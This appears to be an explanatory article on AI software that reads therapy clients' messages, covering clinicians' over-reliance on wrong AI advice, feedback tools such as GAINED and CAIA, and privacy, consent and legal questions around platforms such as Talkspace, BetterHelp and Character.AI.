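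*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of *commission*, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of *omission*, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, therapists who come to depend on crisis alerts may start to skim the messages that don't trigger one.

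Ignoring a useful tool also does harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in general medicine, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult an LLM had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the gullet, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases, and changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after a correct suggestion in only 8%.

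### What therapists miss

Therapists often fail to notice that a client is getting worse. Hannan and colleagues (2005) found that statistical predictions identified such clients better than clinical judgement did. *Evaluating the UE‐ATR Checklist* also describes clinicians' difficulty in recognising unwanted events during therapy, which include strained relationships and stigma as well as worsening symptoms. One reason is that the field has no agreed definition of such events.

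The best-studied remedy is regular questionnaire feedback, in which clients rate their symptoms, often at every session, and the therapist sees how the scores change. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten meta-analyses, which reported small to medium benefits overall. According to *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*, the evidence is strongest for clients who are not progressing as expected, and the benefit depends on how well clinicians interpret the scores.

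Feedback also reduces dropout, but according to *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, many of the studies are small or otherwise weak. Some also used the feedback measures to judge success. A client who discusses a score with the therapist every week may start to answer the questions differently, so a falling score could partly reflect those discussions.

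Questionnaires miss things too. *Deterioration in mental health*, a study of patients' own accounts, found that getting worse involved an overwhelming sense of depletion and trouble functioning, which symptom scores alone cannot capture. A client might well mention these experiences in a message. But the benefits of questionnaire feedback do not automatically extend to software readings of text, because the software infers what clients report themselves on a questionnaire.

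### Feedback drawn from clients' words

The psychotherapy clinic at Osnabrück University in Germany is developing a system that combines the two. *Therapeut:innen-Augmentation durch generative KI* (Lalk, Steinbrenner and Rubel, 2026) describes a working prototype called GAINED (Generative AI for clinical insight and ethical decision-making), which uses recordings of sessions, not typed messages. Software transcribes each session on the clinic's own server, and language models rate how challenging or supportive the therapist was, how active the client was and how far the client carried out therapeutic tasks. The process takes less than ten minutes.

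GAINED takes its depression and well-being scores from questionnaires, so the therapist does not have to rely on a model's estimate of how ill the client is. The screen plots each measure as a line across sessions and gives a reason and a transcript reference for each of the models' ratings. Therapist and client are meant to look at the results together. Patient representatives who helped design the system asked for feedback that is presented as a starting point for discussion, not as authoritative, and that includes strengths as well as problems.

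GAINED also draws a diagram of how interventions, the client's responses and outcomes affect one another in that client's therapy. This diagram calls for caution because a single course of therapy provides few sessions from which to estimate such links, and people tend to read arrows as causes. A client could conclude that an exercise had made them worse when it had only coincided with bad weeks.

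The Osnabrück team plans a three-group trial in which therapists will get no feedback, questionnaire feedback or GAINED feedback, depending on the group. Comparing the last two groups matters most, because it would show whether analysing what clients say adds anything to asking them how they are.

German researchers tested an LLM tool for written counselling with 34 professional counsellors, who exchanged emails over four weeks with 13 trained students playing clients (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026, *CAIA in Practice*). The tool's panels summarised the messages, mapped the client's relationships, suggested hypotheses about what was going on and proposed next steps. Counsellors had one of these panels open during about 43% of the periods in which they were typing replies. They opened the proposals and hypotheses most often, but their written comments on the hypotheses were more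 often negative (7) than positive (3). Some counsellors called the hypotheses helpful, and others called them superficial.

The study measured whether counsellors used the tool, not whether it improved their counselling, and no real clients took part. No published trial appears to show that giving therapists readings of clients' messages helps clients get better. Lalk, Steinbrenner and Rubel conclude that there is little evidence so far that AI of any kind adds to the effects of psychotherapy.

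Even accurate feedback could mislead a therapist. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rate about 119,000 remarks by 37 therapy clients. After more empathic responses from the therapist, clients expressed slightly more sadness, fear and anxiety, and slightly less enjoyment. A therapist who saw only a chart of negative emotion might decide to be less empathic, but clients may have expressed more of it because they felt safe enough to talk about painful things.

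### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Researchers test how clinicians respond to software errors by giving them advice that contains deliberate mistakes. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in written cases. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The clinicians believed that the recommendations came from software, but the researchers had written them and made one in three wrong.

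The clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the fall was statistically significant. Taken at face value, wrong advice lowered the score about twice as much as correct advice raised it. There were two correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the effects cancelled out, and the average with advice was 0.356. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

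The clinicians therefore relied on the advice too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Yet clinicians who reported more familiarity tended to make slightly worse choices. Clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice as after no advice.

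A newer and much smaller experiment is closer to reading messages, because its software labels sentences. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two with the program and two without. The table shows how many correct decisions they made.

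| Participants | No software | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 13 of 20 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 15 of 22 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The trainees made a mistake every time the program did, while the more experienced clinicians mostly did not. But four decisions is a very small sample, and the cases the program got wrong may also be hard for people. Confidence was no lower when the suggestion was wrong.

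The researchers mistakenly left a sentence in one child's notes stating that the child had autism. The program suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six people who saw this suggestion gave the right answer, but only three of the six who worked without the program did. Some readers evidently overlook or discount a plain statement in a long record even without a misleading suggestion from software.

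*Augmentation or erosion?* reports larger effects in radiology. In its experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts were harder to mislead.

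Clinicians' distrust of AI recommendations is not enough to protect people from wrong ones. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, whether it was correct or wrong. How much clinicians rely on software varies with the task and the profession, and nobody has established how much therapists rely on it when reading client messages.

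Almost all of these experiments used existing records, images or invented cases, so ordinary practice, where clinicians can question the patient, may be safer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real medical consultations, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could not tell the two sets apart. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, but that seems too strong. If the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, copying it would barely change their notes, and a few serious errors could go undetected among many ordinary notes.

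### How a wrong label takes hold

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first information one sees. A therapist who sees the label "perfectionism" before reading the Thursday message will probably take "should've started earlier" as a complaint about failing to meet a standard. If the label were "exhaustion", the therapist would probably notice "can't face the worksheet" instead.

People also give more weight to advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants were more likely to trust and accept recommendations that matched their first diagnosis. This tendency makes therapists somewhat less likely to accept a bizarre reading, but it doesn't protect them from a plausible one that repeats their mistake. If a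 therapist already suspects perfectionism, the label can feel like a second opinion, even though it comes from the same 16 words.

In the antidepressant study, explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. A fluent explanation might even make wrong advice more harmful, but the study does not show this. Wrong advice did the most damage when it came with a short list of facts from the patient's history (a score of 0.262). Wrong advice without any explanation scored 0.298, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

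Good writing is a poor guide to where advice comes from. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written advice from experts' advice, and rated the AI's as more emotionally empathic. They also strongly preferred advice they *believed* an expert had written.

Summaries create a different problem, because therapists may read them instead of the messages. Counsellors using CAIA complained that it "entered information with no basis in the message content" and left out crucial facts. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing, while an invented fact can look odd. Therapists interviewed by Wang and colleagues worried most about beginners, who might get stuck on the thought that "the information I found out says it must be true" and leave no room for the client's experience.

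Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to stop responding, which is known as *alert fatigue*. As the previous section showed, a tool that looks for something rare can easily raise more false alarms than true ones. None of the experiments described here measured alert fatigue in therapists, but CAIA's map of relationships is a small parallel. It often gave people the wrong roles, and counsellors opened it less as their cases went on. Ignoring an unreliable map does little harm, but a therapist who starts ignoring crisis alerts may miss a real emergency.

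The slowest of these effects would be a loss of skill. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy argues that psychologists develop judgement by working through unclear cases, making mistakes and revising their views, so tools that do this for them could weaken their reasoning even while their reports still look good. This is an argument rather than a research finding. There are signs, though, that AI feedback can undermine beginners' confidence. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) quotes one participant who said "I questioned myself" after reading an AI's alternative to their own reply.

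### The Thursday message, used badly and well

Suppose software labels the Thursday message "perfectionism", with the explanation that the client sets high standards and criticises themselves for missing them. With four minutes before the next session, the therapist reads the label and the explanation but not the message. The therapist opens the session by saying, "I'd like us to look at your high standards." The client wants to be helpful and remembers once rewriting a school essay five times. The therapist writes "perfectionistic traits, discussed in session" in the record.

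A week later, the software summarises the record and lists perfectionism as a recurring theme. The label, the session note and the summary now all agree, but they are all based on the same short message, apart from one old memory that the therapist's own question prompted. A colleague who takes over the case may see only the conclusion. The client has spent an hour learning to accept imperfect work, but the actual problem is that they never understood the new reporting system at their job and are too embarrassed to ask.

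A more careful therapist reads the message and makes a quick guess, perhaps "tired or embarrassed?", before looking at the label. The therapist then asks, "You wrote that you'd missed the deadline again. What happened?" This question doesn't suggest an answer, so the client can bring up the reporting system. That would help the therapist understand the "lol", and the therapist and client could then plan how to ask a colleague for help.

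This therapist records the date, what the client wrote and what the client said about it, but leaves out the software's label. If perfectionism still seems possible, the therapist can ask about times when the client was happy with rough work, or offer a perfectionism questionnaire. Reading the client's 16 words takes a few seconds, so the label saved almost no time in this case.

### Which remedies have evidence

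Clinicians can check a program's reading if they can see the source text. CAIA placed the emails beside its output and linked many of its statements to the sentences behind them. Counsellors using it moved between its list of facts and its hypotheses more often than chance would predict, which suggests that some were checking one against the other. But the autism program also showed its evidence, underlined in colour, and the trainees still followed its mistakes.

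Another possible safeguard is for clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the software's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images and then saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. People can therefore still be swayed after judging first, and these figures don't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first. Judging first does leave a record of the original opinion, so a therapist can see how often the software changes their mind and whether the change was for the better.

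The best evidence is for telling clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in general medicine. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating averaged from three LLMs, with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

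Checking a reading against other models may not work as well for client messages. Other models can detect a medical error because their training data covered the same medical facts. That data doesn't include why a particular client missed a deadline, so three models could agree on "perfectionism" and the therapist would see a green light on a guess. A more useful signal would show the therapist the evidence for the reading, such as "one message, no earlier examples".

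The evidence for general warnings and training is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes, but the diseases and tissue samples were fictitious. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, errors in ChatGPT's suggestions significantly lowered physicians' scores, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

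Checking with the client is the only way to get facts missing from the text. Masaryk University's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025) describes an analysis of 47 qualitative studies of questionnaire feedback, which found that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists bring the results into the session. No study described here has tested this with readings of messages. Clients may agree with a label out of politeness or because it came from a computer, so the therapist should ask what happened before mentioning the software's reading.

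GAINED shows reasons and margins of error with its ratings, and clients see the results. Its developers teach therapists that the models can produce made-up information, and plan to let therapists and clients record whether they agree with each rating. These responses could reveal frequent mistakes, but agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy if people tend to accept the ratings they see.

### Who answers for an error

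A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists human accountability among its principles for using AI. Its guidance is not a practice guideline or American Psychological Association policy. Under this principle, the therapist who received the Thursday message is accountable for writing "perfectionistic traits" in the record. The software's suggestion explains the mistake, but the therapist could have read the message and did not.

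Therapists can take responsibility only for what they can check. They cannot see whether a company has raised the threshold for crisis alerts, changed its model or never tested the software on people who write like this client. The company should answer for those decisions and for telling therapists about them. Clinics and platforms also share responsibility. If a manager allows an hour for reviewing 40 summaries, each one gets 90 seconds, which is rarely enough to read the week of messages behind it. Requiring a human to approve every reading would leave therapists with the blame for errors they had no time to find.

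## Privacy, consent and the law

When the client in the running example reports a missed deadline, the platform stores a 16-word message. If software then labels the client "perfectionistic" or "depressed", the platform also stores that label, which is personal information the client did not supply and may never see.

### What a reading adds to the record

Software that infers a client's struggles from their messages can reveal something the client chose not to mention. Suppose a client never writes about drinking, but the software detects that their gloomiest messages arrive on mornings after a party and suggests an alcohol problem. The therapist then learns something the client was keeping back or, if the suggestion is wrong, the client's record describes a problem they don't have.

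Software has already put false statements of this kind into therapists' notes. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that AI-written notes offered by Alma, a practice management company, mentioned suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse that nobody had raised in the session. Alma said it was working to correct the problem. Clients don't normally see these notes, so they are unlikely to catch such errors.

A platform can also keep the labels it inferred from messages after deleting the messages themselves. A new therapist may then see "perfectionism" with no way to find out that the label came from one missed deadline.

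Messages also contain information about other people. "My brother is drinking again" is health information about the brother, who never signed up for the app, and the client cannot consent for him. Ding and colleagues obtained informed consent and assent before adolescents donated their Instagram messages, and ran their models locally. But friends and other contacts had written most of the messages, and the donors could not consent for them either.

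### Courts, vendors and what clients leave out

Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* describes a nurse practitioner who lost her job in 2021, late in a pregnancy. She used Talkspace, a benefit from the same employer, to talk about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. She later brought a pregnancy discrimination claim, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers then got a court order for her Talkspace records and produced a transcript of everything she had typed to the therapist. A judge ruled for the employer because the evidence for her claim was too weak.

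A therapist who sees clients in person might write only a few sentences about each session, so a court order would usually expose far less. The article does not mention any software readings among the nurse's records. But a platform that stores labels such as "hopeless" beside each message could have to hand those over too, and a lawyer could search them in seconds.

Client messages may also pass through other companies' computers. Talkspace built the models that write replies for its chatbot, Tee, but it uses services from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic for supporting functions such as security. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) allows it to send these companies relevant conversation content, including health information, but promises that it will ask for explicit permission first. Its contracts forbid the companies to train on the content, or to keep it after processing unless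 the law requires them to.

Therapists can also expose a client's message by pasting it into a general chatbot. BetterHelp's *Data Processing Agreement* forbids the other party from disclosing personal data to "ChatGPT" or other AI. Such a ban is hard to enforce because the company cannot see what a therapist copies into another browser window.

Clients who know all this have a reason to write less freely. ClearHealthCosts retells the story of an Arkansas woman whose therapist proposed recording their session with AI. She asked for time to research it, then realised the recording was already running. She cancelled the appointment and found another therapist. One case can't show how many clients hold back, but the software's readings will be less accurate for those who do. If a client learns that the word "hopeless" triggers a phone call and writes "tired" instead, the software and the therapist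 both lose the cue.

### Removing names from a life story

Companies often respond to such worries by removing names and other identifying details. In June 2026, SimplePractice, which says about 250,000 therapists use its practice management software, began keeping transcripts of therapy sessions. It keeps them by default for therapists who start using its AI note-taking tool after that date, while earlier users have to opt in. According to its *Transcript retention FAQs*, the company first removes the 18 kinds of identifier listed in US health privacy rules, including names, dates and phone numbers, and then cuts the transcript's links to the client and the therapist.

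In the company's example, the edited transcript still describes a woman who takes Prozac and whose anxiety began after she moved to a new apartment, which could fit thousands of people. But if a client says, "I was the only midwife on duty the night the ferry sank," anyone who knows about the accident could probably work out who said it, even though the sentence contains no name, date or address.

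SimplePractice maintains that nobody can link the transcripts back to clients. Crisis Text Line was more cautious with its own data, according to danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd writes that the organisation gave researchers only limited access, under contract, because people might still be identifiable in the scrubbed data. That caution seems justified, since Ding and colleagues cite research in which LLMs inferred personal attributes from text that looked harmless.

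SimplePractice says that it could not find a particular client's transcript if a court demanded it, because it cuts the link between transcripts and clients. This would have protected the nurse in the Talkspace case, but it also means that SimplePractice cannot delete a transcript if the client later changes their mind.

### Accepting terms and agreeing to an analysis

Clients who agree to let software infer their emotional state mostly do so by accepting terms when they sign up. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025) discloses that the company processes clients' communications with therapists to give the therapists "insights on patient needs and behaviours". It also allows Talkspace to use chats to develop new products. Talkspace tells anyone uncomfortable with how it uses data, "please do not use the Services".

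The Talkspace research described earlier relied on this kind of consent. According to Vartiainen and colleagues, clients and therapists had agreed to research use through the terms of service. Princeton University's review board decided the study was not human research because it used existing, de-identified data from people who had already consented. That may satisfy the rules, but someone who joined in 2016 for help with anxiety could hardly have expected researchers to run 13 sentiment measures on their messages a decade later.

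The table compares this with asking about one particular analysis.

| | Accepting terms of service | Agreeing to a specific analysis |
|---|---|---|
| When the client decides | At sign-up, along with everything else | Before software first reads the messages |
| What the client learns | The company may use data to improve its services | Which messages software reads, what it looks for and who sees the result |
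| What happens after a "no" | The client has to find another service | Therapy continues without the readings |
| How the client can change their mind | By closing the account or filing a request | By switching the analysis off |

A specific request could be short:

> May software read your messages to Dr Lee and suggest how you might be feeling? Dr Lee will see the suggestions, and so will you. They are often wrong. If you say no, your therapy stays the same.

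Clients should also be able to choose whether a company keeps their transcripts. In SimplePractice's system, the therapist decides. The company provides a guide and a sample consent form for clients, but tells therapists to ask their licensing boards or lawyers whether they need to update their own forms.

Specific consent is harder to get from someone in crisis, who may not be able to weigh up even a four-sentence notice. Some uses of messages also help people other than the writer. boyd argues that it was ethical to train Crisis Text Line's counsellors with texters' messages without explicit consent, and that it would have been unethical not to. The organisation also used past messages to improve the software that sets the order in which texters are answered. These arguments are strongest when the data stays within the service that people turned to for help.

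### Crisis messages and customer service

Crisis Text Line let its founder start a for-profit company, Loris.ai, kept a significant share in it and gave it controlled access to scrubbed conversations with people who had written to the helpline in distress. According to boyd, the aim was to build training tools that would help more people handle difficult conversations, and some board members also hoped for income. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand sentiment in chats.

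After Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, the privacy group EPIC objected that commercial use of such messages was wrong no matter how thoroughly anyone had removed identifying details. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* states that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. The organisation also added a plain summary to the top of its terms.

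boyd had voted to create Loris and now regrets it. The terms of service allowed the sharing, but boyd had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read them.

### BetterHelp and Cerebral

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against two large therapy companies over data they gave to advertisers. BetterHelp had promised to keep health information private, but in 2023 the FTC charged that it had given email addresses, IP addresses and answers to its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. The questionnaire's topics included depression and suicidal thoughts.

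In one case, BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements. This brought in tens of thousands of paying users. According to the FTC, BetterHelp also displayed a claim that it was "HIPAA certified", although no government agency or other outside body had reviewed whether it complied with that health privacy law.

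The company paid $7.8 million for partial refunds and neither admitted nor denied the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids the company from sharing health information for advertising, including "inferred" and "algorithmic" data. A label such as "probably depressed" therefore gets the same protection as a client's own questionnaire answer.

The order also requires BetterHelp to get people's consent before sharing their personal data with third parties for other purposes. The company must explain what it will share and why, separately from its terms of service, and must let people withdraw their consent. This rule covers only disclosure, so it does not require BetterHelp to ask before its own software scans messages for signs of distress. The order exempts some outside companies, including those that use the data only for necessary and proportionate research to develop BetterHelp's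 products.

Cerebral, whose fast crisis alerts were described earlier, had a much worse record on privacy. In 2024, the FTC charged that tracking tools on its website and apps had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The information included names, prescription histories and other health details. Cerebral had advertised a "safe, secure, and discreet" service but put its disclaimers about data sharing in dense privacy policies. It also mailed postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment.

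Cerebral agreed to a proposed order that would ban it from using health information for most advertising. The order would also require it to pay about $5.1 million in refunds for its cancellation practices and $2 million of a $10 million penalty, because it could not afford the full penalty.

Both cases were about advertising and broken promises, so they do little to restrain a company that discloses its message analysis in its terms and shares the results with no one.

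### Training AI on therapy conversations

Talkspace has openly told investors that its clients' words are valuable. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told a conference in 2025 that the company had 140 million messages and 8 billion words. According to Proof News, he later said on an earnings call that the data had helped train the company's chatbot. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* reports that the chatbot, Tee, which launched in June 2026, was built on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data.

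Talkspace tells investors that the data is anonymous, and its policy mentions product development. Clients in the European Union can opt out of some processing. Americans have no similar opt-out, though they can ask the company to delete their data. Deletion doesn't remove what a model has already learned from someone's messages.

SimplePractice says that it is not training a model. Its staff use retained transcripts to see where the note-taking tool goes wrong and to rewrite the instructions they give to Anthropic's model. One aim is to help the tool recognise "therapeutic progress and client sentiment". This differs technically from training because the model's parameters don't change, so they can't store a client's story. But a worried client would probably want to know that staff still use what clients said in therapy to improve a commercial product that infers emotion.

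### Chats for sale in a bankruptcy

Promises about data can also fail when a company runs out of money. Character.AI, a companion service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its business, including users' chats. Users had confided in characters that presented themselves as therapists, although the service did not provide therapy.

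Before the auction planned for December 1, attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to reject the sale. According to the California attorney general, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile. The data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, so a buyer would get the company's assessments of users as well as their messages.

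The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised never to sell personal information. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, that the only bidder known before the auction was formed one day before it was selected. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can approve a transfer even if the privacy policy forbids it, after appointing a privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing.

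Therapy platforms can also be sold. Talkspace's policy lets it pass personal data to a buyer in a merger or bankruptcy, and the hospital company Universal Health Services agreed in March 2026 to buy Talkspace for $835 million.

### When US health privacy law applies

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Whether HIPAA protects a message depends on who holds the message, not how sensitive it is. The law covers health insurers, data clearinghouses and providers who handle billing and similar transactions electronically, along with companies that process patient data for them. Most consumer apps fall outside it, as Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, written for the app maker Veisund.

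| Where someone writes "I can't cope" | Does HIPAA usually apply? |
|---|---|
| To a therapist on a platform that bills insurers | Yes |
| In a journaling app that they downloaded themselves | No |
| In the same app, if their clinic supplies it and has the company process patient data | Yes |
| To a general chatbot | No |

Privacy terms can differ even between services from the same company. Talkspace treats its US therapy clients' data as protected under HIPAA, but the policy for Tee, another of its services, applies the company's HIPAA notice only to the care of people who become Talkspace members.

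HIPAA also lets providers use health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without written authorisation. Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy* lists reviewing therapists' performance and analysing information to create new models of treatment among these operations. Software that labels messages for a client's own therapist would therefore rarely need separate consent under HIPAA. HIPAA does not cover data stripped of identifiers.

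The law gives extra protection to *psychotherapy notes*, but it defines them as a professional's own notes on a session, kept separate from the rest of the record. An automatic transcript of messages or a label in the main record probably doesn't qualify.

Apps outside HIPAA face other rules. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) explicitly covers health information that companies infer from other data with algorithms or machine learning. It requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than the service needs.

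### Inferred emotions in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveals someone's physical or mental health. Companies need a specific legal ground to process it, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care by someone bound to secrecy. A clinic might rely on the second ground to show a therapist readings of a patient's emotional state, but that ground would be hard to apply to advertising or an unrelated product.

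The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In 2022, it ruled that information counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it. The case concerned officials whose partners' names could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A label of "depressed" is therefore health data even if it is wrong.

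The label "frustrated" less obviously reveals anything about health, and in a customer service chat it probably doesn't. But a therapy platform attaches the label to someone known to be in therapy, so the company would be wise to treat it as health data.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data is data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines confirm that the definition covers inferring emotion from the way someone types, but not from the content of written text.

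The emotion recognition rules therefore don't apply if software reads a client's typed "I'm fine", but they do if it analyses the tremor in a voice message saying the same thing. The Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, and elsewhere it generally requires whoever uses them to inform the people concerned. This boundary has little to do with how revealing the data is, since a typed confession can disclose far more than a shaky voice. Other parts of the Act may still apply to text software, especially if its purpose makes it a medical device.

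### Illinois and other states

Illinois has the law that bears most directly on inferring emotional states from messages. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also bars those professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states".

Taken literally, this would forbid a therapist to use software that labels the Thursday message "guilt", even with the client's consent. It might also forbid crisis alerts, since suicidal intent is a mental state. Yet therapists may still use AI under the Act to prepare notes and to track progress in anonymised data, provided they review the results. The Act does not define "detect". A summary that repeats a client's statement "I felt guilty" seems safe, but adding "client appears depressed" looks like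 detection, and AI can easily add such an inference when it writes a note.

If therapists use AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, the Act requires written consent to that specific purpose, and accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent.

The Act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy. A journaling app is therefore allowed to label its users' emotions without anyone checking the labels, while a therapist who could check them is barred from using the same feature. The ban prevents therapists from relying too heavily on such labels, but it also rules out careful use.

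Other states have taken different approaches:

- Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts companies from selling or sharing what users type, with exceptions such as sharing that the service needs to work.
- New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and respond to them.
- California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking.

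New York requires companies to look for a mental state that Illinois forbids therapists to detect with AI. The laws cover different services, so they don't strictly conflict, but a company that offers both therapy and a companion chatbot would need separate rules for each.

### Safeguards and their limits

Processing messages on the client's phone or the clinic's own server keeps them away from outside model providers. But the strongest commercial models run only on large companies' computers, so a clinic that processes messages locally may have to accept less accurate results. Local processing also doesn't stop a court from demanding the software's label once a therapist has copied it into the client's record.

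Deleting data sooner limits how much a thief, a buyer or a lawyer can get. The note-taking company Berries told NPR that it deletes session audio immediately (Michigan Public, 2026). But providers often have to keep treatment records for years. Deleting only the source text can also make matters worse, because nobody can then check the inference drawn from it. It would be safer to delete an inference no later than the message it came from, unless the therapist has confirmed it with the client and recorded what the client said.

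A ban on secondary use can stop a company from turning treatment data into advertising or products. The ban has to list the prohibited uses, because a promise not to "train AI" still allows staff to study transcripts and rewrite prompts. It should also bind any future owner. Clients can't see whether a company complies, so contracts need to be backed by outside audits.

The right to see and correct a reading of one's emotional state is the most direct safeguard against mistakes. Under HIPAA, clients can see records that providers use to make decisions about them and can ask for changes. A provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but it must let the client add a statement of disagreement. The GDPR gives people similar rights. Talkspace accepts requests to access or correct personal data, but it asks for a form and a copy of photo identification. Few clients will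 send these to dispute a single label, especially since they may not know it exists.

A correction must also reach every copy. Suppose the client who sent the Thursday message finds "perfectionism" in the record and explains that the real problem was a new reporting system at work. The company could mark the label as rejected by the client and remove it from later summaries, which could otherwise list perfectionism again. That would be more useful than replying that the entry is accurate because the software did produce the label.
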